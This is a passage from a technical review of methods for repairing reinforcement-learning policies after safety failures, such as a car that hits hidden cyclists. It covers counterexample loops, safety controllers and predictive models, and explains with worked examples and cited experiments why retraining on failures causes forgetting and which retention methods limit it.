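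The car then drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. A crash scored −1, reaching the target scored 1, and an episode with neither scored about 0, so the average would stay the same if caution prevented one crash but also kept the car from reaching the target once. Ferguson and Law don't report crashes and arrivals separately, so we can't tell whether the car became safer. The replay was also imprecise, because the other car moved at random and the same start might not lead to the same danger.

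### Optimising against counterexamples

Restarts give the agent more practice but don't require it to succeed. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, make success a condition of the training problem. A *counterexample* in their paper is a starting state from which the current policy reaches an unsafe state. For a set $S^c$ of known counterexamples, the repair has to solve

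$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\bigl[G(\tau(s_0,\pi_\theta))\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau(s_0,\pi_\theta)\ \text{being safe for every}\ s_0 \in S^c,$$

where $\tau(s_0,\pi_\theta)$ is the run that the policy produces from $s_0$ and $G$ is its return. The average covers all allowed starting states, so the return on ordinary scenarios remains part of the objective. The procedure is a loop:

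1. A search program looks for counterexamples and puts them in $S^c$.
2. The training program changes the weights until the policy is safe from every state in $S^c$, while keeping the return as high as possible.
3. The search program examines the new policy and adds any new counterexamples to the old ones.
4. If any state in $S^c$ still leads to danger, the loop returns to step 2.

The guarantee depends on the search program. A *falsifier* reports only real counterexamples but can miss some, like the failure searches in the previous section. A *verifier* finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the policy is safe from every allowed starting state. But the loop may never end, because each repair can introduce new failures.

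Step 2 is difficult because a safety violation depends on a whole run. Checking a new set of weights means simulating that run again, and a gradient that passes back through hundreds of decisions can grow uncontrollably large. Boetius and Leue replace the run with a prediction from a second network, the *safety critic*. It estimates

$$V(s) = \min_{t}\, c(s_t),$$

the worst safety score $c$ at any moment of a run from $s$. The score is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Suppose a car must stay at least half a metre from cyclists and $c$ is the gap minus 0.5. If the car's closest pass is at 0.2 metres, the value of that start is −0.3. The condition in the training problem then becomes $\tilde{V}(s_0) \ge 0$ for every counterexample, where $\tilde{V}$ is the critic's estimate.

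In each round, the program first trains the critic network, requiring it to give a negative value to every state in $S^c$ from which the current policy fails. It then updates the policy network to raise the return, for example with a penalty whenever the critic's value for a counterexample is below zero. In the paper's formulas, the critic receives only the state, so a change to the policy couldn't affect its prediction. A working version would also need to give the critic the policy's action.

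A faulty critic can stall the repair in two ways. First, if the true value of a start is −0.3 but the critic gives 0.1, the condition already appears to hold, so the repair doesn't change the policy. Boetius and Leue therefore repair the critic too. Second, the critic can forget, because after the first round the program trains it on the new policy's failures and no longer on the original policy's. The critic may then rate the original behaviour as safe, the policy may return to it, and the loop can repeat forever. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data, which is a form of rehearsal.

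Their paper contains no experiments. The closest evidence comes from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), which tests counterexample loops without a critic. The controllers have to keep a car from hitting a vehicle ahead that drives at constant speed. A verifier identified the regions where a controller could fail, and the researchers fine-tuned the controller on these failures together with safe steps from its original behaviour. They repeated this until the verifier certified the controller as safe.

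The fine-tuning succeeded but changed far more behaviour than just the failures. By the paper's measure, it changed about 97% of the behaviour of a controller that divides its inputs into small cells and assigns one action to each. It changed about 48% of a conventional neural network's behaviour, and those changes were small on average. The paper's own method, ReachECO, leaves the weights unchanged and overrides the action only in selected cells. It changed about 8% of the behaviour and also obtained the certificate.

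All three repairs used exact knowledge of the states from which a collision is inevitable, which developers don't have for most systems. Given only the definition of a collision, ReachECO still certified every controller and changed about 13% of the behaviour. Another 200,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a tool for training agents on formal specifications, gave unstable results. The reward fell substantially in some runs, and no controller avoided every collision in testing. The comparison covers only one simple task with two input quantities, and ReachECO needs a controller that works with cells.

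### Learning from a safety controller

A critic can predict danger, but it doesn't propose a safe action. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a *safety controller* for this, a program that plans with a model of how the system moves. At each step, the controller checks whether the policy's proposed action can be followed by actions that keep the system safe for a fixed number of steps. If so, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the controller replaces it with the first action of a safe sequence, if one exists under the model.

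Leaving the controller running would slow the agent's decisions. In the paper's driving simulation, the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. The policy chose one in 0.0003 seconds, but the controller took 0.39 seconds on average. Frequent switching between the policy and the controller also made the car's speed uneven. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the policy until the controller has little or nothing left to correct.

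*Naive repair* runs the policy and the controller together and records every state and the action finally taken. It then uses ordinary supervised learning to adjust the policy's weights so that its actions move closer to the recorded ones. It repeats this process, adding the new records to the old ones, until the controller no longer intervenes.

The policy can copy the controller perfectly and still lose performance, because the controller was built for safety and not for the task. Zhou and colleagues give an upper limit for the extra cost when the controller intervenes. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and a run lasts $H$ steps, the extra cost is at most

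$$\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \frac{\epsilon_3 (H-1)H}{2},$$

where $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ are the probabilities that the controller intervenes in at least one, two and three states during a run. The formula assumes that the original policy was optimal for the task. It shows that repeated interventions are the main concern, but it is loose. With $H = 100$ and $\epsilon_3 = 0.02$, the last term is already 99, about as much as a whole run can cost.

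To limit the loss, Zhou and colleagues add *minimally deviating repair*. Among the policies that never trigger the controller, it looks for the one whose actions stay closest to those of the original policy $\pi_{\theta_0}$, measured by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \bigl\lVert \pi_\theta(x_t) - \pi_{\theta_0}(x_t) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

This sum comes from a KL divergence between the runs of the two policies. The method starts with safe runs from the naive repair. An optimiser shifts the states and actions in these runs slightly to bring the policy closer to its original behaviour, using the model of the dynamics to keep the runs physically possible and safe. The policy then trains on the shifted runs. If this makes it unsafe again, the method repeats the naive repair.

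Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on Mountain Car, with the added requirement that the car reach the top slowly. The original policy, trained by reinforcement learning, took 83.8 steps on average and always arrived too fast. Naive repair met the requirement but raised the average to 89.3 steps, an increase of almost 7%. Minimally deviating repair also met it and took 84.9 steps, about 1% more than the original.

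In the driving test, the original policy had learned from a person's driving to keep a car in the middle of its lane at 8 metres per second. When a patch of ice was added to a roundabout, the car skidded out of its lane and didn't return within the required five seconds. The table shows how each version drove.

| Version | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
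|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Original, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Minimally deviating repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

Both repairs brought the car back into its lane without the controller's help, even though the controller used only a rough model of the car. As a small retention test, the team then removed the ice and tested both policies again. The naively repaired car steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane, because it had learned to correct for a skid at that place even when it wasn't skidding. The car with the minimally deviating repair stayed in its lane. The result comes from only one roundabout, but it shows a regression that testing only the failing scenario would have missed.

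In the Mountain Car experiment, Zhou and colleagues repaired a neural network policy trained with PPO. They published this work in 2020 and already called it *policy repair*, although Tappler and colleagues believed that their own 2024 paper was the first to discuss repairing deep reinforcement-learning policies. Zhou and colleagues repair the policy by supervised learning, while Tappler and colleagues continue with reinforcement learning.

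### Training through a predictive model

When a full model of the dynamics isn't available, the correction can come from a model that predicts only the relevant danger, such as a collision. SARP, the method in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024), first trains a policy to imitate a person and then uses such a model to repair it. It still needs demonstrations to teach the task, but they needn't show how to recover from a failure.

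For each recorded state, the program takes the policy's action and calculates how far the predicted result violates a safety constraint. It writes this violation as $g_i$, which is zero when constraint $i$ holds. The repair then minimises

$$\lVert \pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert^2 - \sum_i \lambda_i g_i + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i g_i^2.$$

The first term keeps the policy close to the original. The other two penalise predicted violations, and the program adjusts the multipliers $\lambda_i$ and increases $\mu$ after each round until the constraints hold for every recorded state. The predictor must be differentiable so the program can calculate how a small change in the policy's weights would change the predicted danger. The repair itself needs no further interaction with the robot, which is useful for the paper's second application, a lower-leg prosthesis, because trial and error could hurt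 the wearer. In that application, the predictor estimates pressure on the foot.

Majd and colleagues steered a robot through a simulated hospital by joystick for half an hour to record demonstrations, then let it wander for three hours to collect data for the collision predictor. Both ordinary performance and safety improved after the repair. The robot reached its goal in 98.1% of test runs, up from 68.7%, and 97.8% of the recorded samples were safe, up from 74.4%.

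Compared with two safe reinforcement-learning methods, SARP reached slightly more goals in far less time but left more unsafe samples. Both methods started from the same original policy as SARP. After three hours of training, they reached the goal in at most 78.2% of runs. After 18 to 30 hours, they reached it in 90.4% to 96.8% of runs, and 0.1% to 0.6% of their samples were unsafe, compared with about 2.2% for SARP. SARP's constraints apply only to the recorded states and depend on the accuracy of the predictor.

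### What each method requires

The choice between these methods depends largely on what the developers already have.

| Method | Resettable simulator | Safety specification | Model of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-retrain | Yes, for restarts in retrain areas | A signal for each violation | No |
| Catastrophe replay | Yes, for stored starting states | A negative reward for failure | No |
| Counterexamples with a safety critic | Yes, to recheck counterexamples | A score for how safe each state is | Only if the search program uses one |
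| Safety controller | To run the policy and controller together | A score for how safe each state is | Yes, though it can be approximate |
| SARP | Not during the repair | Differentiable constraints | A learned predictor of the danger |

For the driver that hits hidden cyclists, restarts would be the easiest method to set up if a simulator can place a cyclist behind a van. But they would help the least, because the policy must find the safe action by trial and error. A safety controller supplies that action directly, but its model has to allow for a cyclist that the sensors can't see. Zhou and colleagues' method needs neither the original training data nor the original reward, so it also suits developers who received the policy from someone else, as long as they can change its weights.

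## Why does training on failures damage behaviour that worked?

In the roundabout test, the naively repaired car steered inwards even after the ice had gone, because the same weights control its steering on ice and on dry road. The damage from a repair depends on how closely the situations are linked inside the network and on whether training returns to those the agent already handled well.

### A driver with two weights

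A policy with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It brakes with probability

$$P(\text{brake} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)}}.$$

The input $x$ has two numbers. The first is 1 at every junction, and the second is 1 only if a van blocks the view. The car should brake in the failing state A, where $x = (1, 1)$, and drive on in the ordinary state B, where $x = (1, 0)$. The old weights are $w = (-2, 0)$, so the van has no effect and the car brakes with probability 0.12 in both states.

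Suppose developers now train on A alone. Each step moves the weights in the direction that most increases the log-probability of braking there. With a step size of 1, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \bigl(1 - P(\text{brake} \mid x_A)\bigr)\, x_A.$$

Since $x_A = (1, 1)$, every step adds the same amount to both weights.

| Steps on A | Weights | Braking in A | Braking in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2.00, 0.00) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
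| 1 | (−1.12, 0.88) | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (−0.56, 1.44) | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 3 | (−0.27, 1.73) | 0.81 | 0.43 |

After three steps, the car brakes at 43% of ordinary junctions (B), although B never appeared in the training data. The first weight affects braking everywhere, and the second only when there is a van. Raising either one makes braking in A more likely, so we can't tell from A's data which of them should change. More training on A makes the problem worse, and by the time the car brakes in A with probability 0.88, it also stops at half of all ordinary junctions.

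Adding B to the training data fixes this. Each step then also subtracts $P(\text{brake} \mid x_B)\, x_B$, which lowers only the first weight. Six steps on both states, starting again from the old weights, give a braking probability of 0.82 in A and 0.27 in B. Further steps move the two probabilities further apart. The weights $(-3, 6)$, for example, give 0.95 and 0.05. Two weights are therefore enough to handle both states, and the damage came from leaving B out of the training data.

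### From two weights to a network

In the example, each step on A moves the score $w \cdot x$ in B by half as much as in A, because $x_A \cdot x_B = 1$ and $x_A \cdot x_A = 2$. In a neural network, the gradients of the score take the place of the inputs. If $f$ is the network's score for braking and $e_A$ is the remaining error in A, one small step of size $\alpha$ changes the score in B by about

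$$\Delta f(B) \approx \alpha\, e_A\, \nabla_\theta f(A) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(B).$$

B stays the same if the two gradients are at right angles and moves with A if they point in similar directions. Situations that the network represents similarly tend to have similar gradients, so a repair is most likely to disturb the harmless scenarios that resemble the failures.

This formula holds only while the weights stay close to where they started. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a linear approximation describes fine-tuned language models. The KL divergence between the real model and its approximation was at most 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on example answers. The approximation also became less accurate with longer reinforcement learning. The two-weight arithmetic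 is therefore a reasonable guide to short reinforcement-learning repairs of such models, but a poor guide to repairs by imitation.

An older Atari experiment shows that the damage can occur in layers that tasks share. Ribeiro and colleagues gave each game its own output layers, which did not change during training on other games. Even so, after 50,000 episodes of a new game, all three agents had forgotten the games they learned before. The forgetting must have come from changes to the input layers, which the games shared. Each agent was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

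### How a changed policy changes its own data

Unlike a supervised network, a reinforcement-learning agent partly chooses its own training examples, because its actions determine which states it reaches next. This can protect old behaviour. If the two-weight driver's episodes included ordinary junctions, its needless stops there would lower the return and training would correct them. But training won't correct them if every episode starts beside a van and ends soon afterwards.

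The damage can also spread to places where the repair hasn't yet changed the agent's behaviour. Suppose a roundabout lies beyond five ordinary junctions and a needless stop at any of them ends the episode. The old policy passes all five in $0.88^5$, or 53%, of episodes. After three steps on A alone, this falls to $0.57^5$, or about 6%. The agent now gets about a ninth of its earlier practice at the roundabout. If later updates damage its driving there, training has little data to repair it. On-policy methods make this worse because they discard old experience after each round of updates.

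The training score may not show the loss. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent that stopped training on some tasks during the run. Between training steps 350 and 500, its mean reward on these dropped tasks fell by about 0.10, and the share it solved in all four attempts fell from about 0.87 to 0.70. The training score couldn't show this decline because it covered only the tasks still in use. Some of the loss came from faulty output. In one collection of tasks, the number of runs that ended with malformed or cut-off output rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200.

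Average scores can hide regressions too. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tested a model on 700 problems, with 64 attempts at each, before and after reinforcement learning. The model got worse at 13.0% of them. It even got worse at 12.6% of the problems it had originally solved more than 90% of the time, although its average on those problems stayed close to perfect. Some of the smaller declines may be due to chance.

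### Four parking tasks in a row

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied forgetting in a simulated car that learned perpendicular parking, then diagonal parking at 25° and at 50°, then parallel parking. The tasks differed only in the angle of the spaces. The car trained on each task for 500,000 steps, and the researchers tested it on all four throughout.

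The study compared three algorithms. PPO is on-policy, while Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy and here kept its latest million steps in a replay buffer. Drama is model-based, meaning it learns to predict how the environment behaves, and trains a PPO agent in the environment it predicts.

PPO and Drama lost most of their ability to park in perpendicular spaces soon after the switch to 25° spaces. By the end of the sequence, PPO's performance on the first three tasks had fallen by an average of 0.904, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Drama's model of the car's movement could in principle have worked for every task, but its policy still adapted to the current task. Nolle and colleagues found no direct advantage in the model-based approach.

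SAC retained its perpendicular parking skill until around step 1.25 million. Up to step one million, its buffer held all the data from the first task, so SAC was in effect training on the old and new tasks together. After that, new steps began to replace the oldest ones, and by step 1.25 million perpendicular parking made up only a quarter of the buffer. This timing supports the explanation that replay protected the old skill, but SAC also differs from PPO in other ways, and the experiment didn't vary the buffer size. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) compared buffer sizes and found high, unstable forgetting with small buffers and the best results with medium-sized ones.

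Training on perpendicular parking also slightly improved 25° parking before the agents had practised it. Similarity between tasks can therefore transfer a useful skill to a new task as well as let later training damage the old one. Starting with parallel parking lowered the agents' final success rates on the other three tasks. None of the algorithms learned parallel parking well, even on its own, partly because the reward treated a car facing backwards in the space as badly parked.

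To check whether the networks were too small, Nolle and colleagues chose one of the four tasks at random for each episode. After two million steps in total, the agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on that task alone. As in the two-weight example, a single set of weights could handle all the tasks if the data kept including them. The study's success rates don't separate crashes from running out of time, so they don't show how dangerous the forgetting was.

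### Why on-policy training often forgets less

In the parking study, the on-policy method forgot sooner than the method with a replay buffer. Work on language models instead compares on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce fixed example answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with three billion weights on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot policy to pick up a can. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. They tried dozens of settings. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them as it improved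 performance on the new task.

They found that one quantity, measured on inputs $x$ from the new task $\tau$, predicts the forgetting:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. They tested this most thoroughly on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd from even digits. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothes. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

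The digit task also shows why the training methods differ. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counts as a correct answer. If the examples label every even digit "0", supervised fine-tuning forces the network to give that one answer. Reinforcement learning rewards all the correct answers equally, so the network can keep giving the ones it already tended to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing tendencies, the network forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, so the amount of forgetting depended on which solution it learned.

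*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theoretical analysis of a linear policy much like the two-weight driver. Even correct demonstrations can shift old decisions if they consistently favour one correct answer over others for reasons of style.

Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning by lowering the probability of wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. The two on-policy methods retained old skills better than the two that used fixed answers, whether or not they penalised mistakes.

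*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same advantage. The table gives its results, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. GRPO is a kind of reinforcement learning that scores attempts in groups. The losses are averages over other tasks, including two sets of safety tests, and a negative loss is a slight improvement.

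| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing this penalty made little difference in most of these experiments, which again suggests that on-policy data is the main cause. The exception was Llama models trained to follow instructions.

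Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this advantage. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), one supervised model did better than the reinforcement-learning models on a science test outside its training. The example answers it was trained on came from a closely related model, so learning them probably required less change.

### Does divergence on the new task predict forgetting?

Later work supports the link between divergence and forgetting less strongly than the digit experiment does. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but it had only six results for each combination of model and dataset. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026)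 found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits of a three-billion-weight model, but learning was slower. Its results also suggest that divergence in the outputs doesn't fully explain forgetting.

The two-weight driver shows how the prediction can fail. Weights of $(-2, 3.47)$ make the car brake with probability 0.81 in A and leave its braking probability in B unchanged at 0.12. Three steps of training on A alone produce the same policy in A, and therefore the same divergence there, about 1.13, but they also make the car stop at 43% of ordinary junctions. The difference between the two repairs can be detected only by measuring in B.

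Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the corresponding argument for language models. They prove that the change in expected return on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference in reward, $H$ is the number of decisions, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per decision, measured on the old task. Suppose the driver earns 1 for driving on in B and 0 for braking. The divergence in B is 0.235, so the formula allows a loss of up to 0.34, and the actual loss is 0.31. The limit is much less informative for long answers. With 1,000 decisions and an average divergence of only 0.01, it exceeds the whole range of the reward. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives an exact version for supervised learning.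 Once a network has fully learned an old task, the later increase in its prediction loss equals the divergence between its old and new predictions on that task's inputs.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning avoids forgetting over several tasks. They trained a vision-language model on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy was 62.8% when each task was tested immediately after training on it, but 40.3% at the end of the sequence. Three versions of reinforcement learning lost between 11 and 14 percentage points, which is less than supervised fine-tuning lost but far more than the results of Shenfeld and colleagues would suggest.

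Adding a penalty for divergence on the current task reduced the loss to 6.5 points on this model, but it didn't consistently improve final accuracy across the three model sizes tested. Luo and colleagues misread *RL's Razor* when they attribute part of its explanation to such a penalty, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one.

### When the training data are all failures

*RL's Razor* doesn't test training on failures alone. It trains models on complete new tasks, which include examples that the original model can already handle. Its theory also assumes that the old policy succeeds at least some of the time. If $p$ is the probability that the old policy acts correctly in a situation, then the closest policy that always acts correctly lies at a divergence of

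$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log p.$$

This divergence is measured in the opposite direction to the one that best predicted forgetting, although it predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment. The minimum is about 2.1 for the driver that brakes in A with probability 0.12, and 6.9 for a driver that brakes only once in a thousand attempts. In a failing scenario $p$ is usually low, so even the smallest complete repair requires a large change. In the digit task, reinforcement learning stayed close to the original policy by choosing among several correct answers, which it can't do when only one action is safe.

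In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning preserved an old skill well when the new target was near the model's existing behaviour, but began to forget it as the target moved further away. The theory in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) predicts that the damage comes from overlap between old and new behaviour, and that there is very little when the two are well separated. Such overlap is likely between a junction where the car must brake and a similar one where it must not.

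Nguyen and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a repair on failures alone. They sorted maths problems by how often a model solved them and trained separate copies of the model on the easy ones, the hard ones or the full set. They left out problems that remained unsolved after training. After 512 training steps, they measured the share of test problems that each copy solved at least once in 128 attempts.

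| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard problems only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy problems only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

At this stage, training on hard problems did the least harm and slightly improved two of the three results. But one success in 128 attempts is a weak standard for safety, because a car gets only one attempt at each junction.

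The researchers then continued training on the hard problems up to step 2,048. As the model gradually forgot easier problems, its average accuracy on MATH-500 fell, and so did the share of problems it could solve within 128 attempts. But it kept improving throughout on problems that the original model had never solved, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the damage. In a smaller experiment on recognising digits, training on rare digits also steadily increased the errors on common ones.

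## Which methods keep the earlier behaviour, and at what cost?

In the two-weight example, adding ordinary junctions to the training data stopped the damage. This can be difficult with a real agent, because developers may no longer have the original data or may be unable to afford to retrain on all of it. Most retention methods therefore keep something smaller, such as a copy of the old weights or a sample of old situations, and use it to hold the new policy close to the old one. Others leave the old network unchanged and add a new one to handle the failures.

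Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, compared four retention methods on two video games and a simulated robot arm. They asked why fine-tuning so often wasted skills that agents already had for a new task.

### Near and far states

In their account, a task has *near* states, which the agent reaches easily from the start, and *far* states, which it reaches only through the near ones. In a video game, the first level is near and the later levels are far. Suppose an agent already plays the later levels well. Fine-tuning begins on the first level, and these updates also change the weights that the later levels depend on. By the time the agent reaches those levels, it may no longer play them well.

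This happens in two typical situations. In a *state coverage gap*, the old policy performs well in far states but never learned what to do in near ones. For example, a robot arm that can pick up objects but has never opened a drawer has to take an object out of one. In the experiments, the arm forgot how to pick things up before it learned to open the drawer. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the old policy is a slightly flawed copy of a good one. Its small errors add up, so most episodes end before the agent reaches the far states. While training corrects the errors in near states, the skills for far states decay.

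A toy problem shows how forgetting happens. A walker has to go right for $M$ squares to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its only input $o$ is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and it goes right with probability $\sigma(w\,o + b)$. The old policy has learned only the way back. If it learned this mainly through a negative $b$, training on the way out raises $b$ and the walker forgets how to return. If it learned this mainly through a negative $w$, the policy is already nearly correct on the way out, because the input there has the opposite sign. Forgetting also got worse as $M$ grew, because the walker reached the apple less often and so got less practice at returning.

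Starting every repair episode in a failing scenario creates a coverage gap, because the old policy acts wrongly there but correctly in most other places. Training on whole episodes from ordinary starts creates something closer to an imperfect cloning gap.

### Four ways to protect a skill

Each method adds something to ordinary reinforcement learning. Below, $\theta^*$ stands for the old weights and $\pi_*$ for the old policy.

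*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old behaviour:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2.$$

The importance $F_i$ of weight $i$ is the average squared gradient of the old policy's log-probabilities with respect to that weight, measured on old data. It is large if a tiny change to the weight would noticeably change the old policy's choices. For the two-weight driver in the ordinary state B, where $x = (1, 0)$, the importance is about 0.105 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so EWC penalises changes to the first weight but not to the second. With enough training, the second weight grows until the car brakes beside vans, and the first returns to its old value, so the car drives through ordinary junctions as before.

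Few weights in a large network are this easy to separate. The formula also treats each weight independently, even though two changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. The importance values apply only to small changes from the old weights.

*Behavioural cloning*, in general, means training a policy to imitate recorded behaviour. As a retention method, it uses a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ of old states together with the old policy's action probabilities in them:

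$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\bigr].$$

The weights can take any values as long as the policy still acts as before in the stored states. The program draws those states from the buffer, so it keeps training the network on them even when the agent doesn't visit them.

*Kickstarting* uses the same divergence but measures it in the states that the agent currently visits:

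$$L_{\text{KS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\bigr].$$

It needs no old data, only a working copy of the old policy, which the program queries in every new state.

The fourth method, *episodic memory*, keeps old experience in the replay buffer and trains on it alongside new experience. In the robot experiments, 10,000 old steps permanently filled a tenth of the buffer, but in the Mario repair, new experience gradually overwrote the old agent's play. Episodic memory works only with off-policy algorithms, since on-policy ones can become unstable when trained on data from another policy.

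### Results from two games and a robot arm

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates a new layout for every game, so an agent can't memorise a route. The old policy had learned from 115 billion recorded steps to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program. It scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend regularly went deeper. This difference is an imperfect cloning gap. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the old policy with a version of PPO and tested the final policy from each training run on 1,000 games.

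| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning lost nearly all of the old policy's ability and ended with a lower score than an agent trained from scratch. EWC preserved more of that ability, but its final score was also lower than the old policy's. Kickstarting doubled the old policy's score, setting a record for neural networks in this version of the game.

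The comparison with plain fine-tuning isn't fully controlled. In the runs with retention methods, the team switched off the usual bonus for varied actions, which plain fine-tuning apparently kept. That bonus makes a policy more random, so it may have contributed to the collapse. The behavioural cloning runs also used about 8,000 of AutoAscend's own games instead of the old policy's play.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, the old policy had been trained only from Room 7 onwards and now had to start in Room 1. With plain fine-tuning, its success rate in Room 7 fell sharply while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its old level. Behavioural cloning and EWC kept the Room 7 success rate stable, and behavioural cloning also earned the highest return in the whole game. EWC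 learned faster than plain fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower return. In tests with other starting rooms, behavioural cloning prevented the early drop for all but Room 14.

The robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The old policy always succeeded at the last two stages but couldn't do the first two. With behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes. Episodic memory came second and EWC third. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps of it, the network still gave many of the correct actions a high probability, but its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had dropped to zero, because forgetting a few actions is enough to make a long task fail.

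Reversing the order of the stages supports the explanation that the skills decayed because the arm didn't practise them during training. When the two familiar stages came first, the arm practised them from the beginning. Plain fine-tuning then caused no forgetting, and the retention methods gave no clear benefit.

### Why kickstarting fails in a coverage gap

Kickstarting, the best method in NetHack, failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot arm. It penalises divergence from the old policy in the states the agent currently visits, which are near states at the start of training. The old policy never learned to hammer, so its action probabilities beside the nail are arbitrary, and the penalty pushes the new policy back towards them while it is trying to learn the task. Meanwhile, the agent never reaches the peg or the wall, so the penalty does not protect the skills it will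 need there. Behavioural cloning avoids both problems because its buffer holds only states in which the old policy was competent.

In NetHack, the old policy was roughly right almost everywhere, so copying it in the states the agent visited did little harm. The program also halved the strength of the penalty about every 35,000 updates, which gave the policy more freedom as it improved. Kickstarting was still weak at preserving the ability to solve the box-pushing puzzles in Sokoban, a side branch of the game that gives no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment, because the agent seldom got there early in training. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on these puzzles throughout.

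This is a reason to prefer stored states when repairing an agent. Near a van that hides a cyclist, the old driver's probabilities are worse than arbitrary ones because they are known to cause a collision.

### What the experiments leave open for repair

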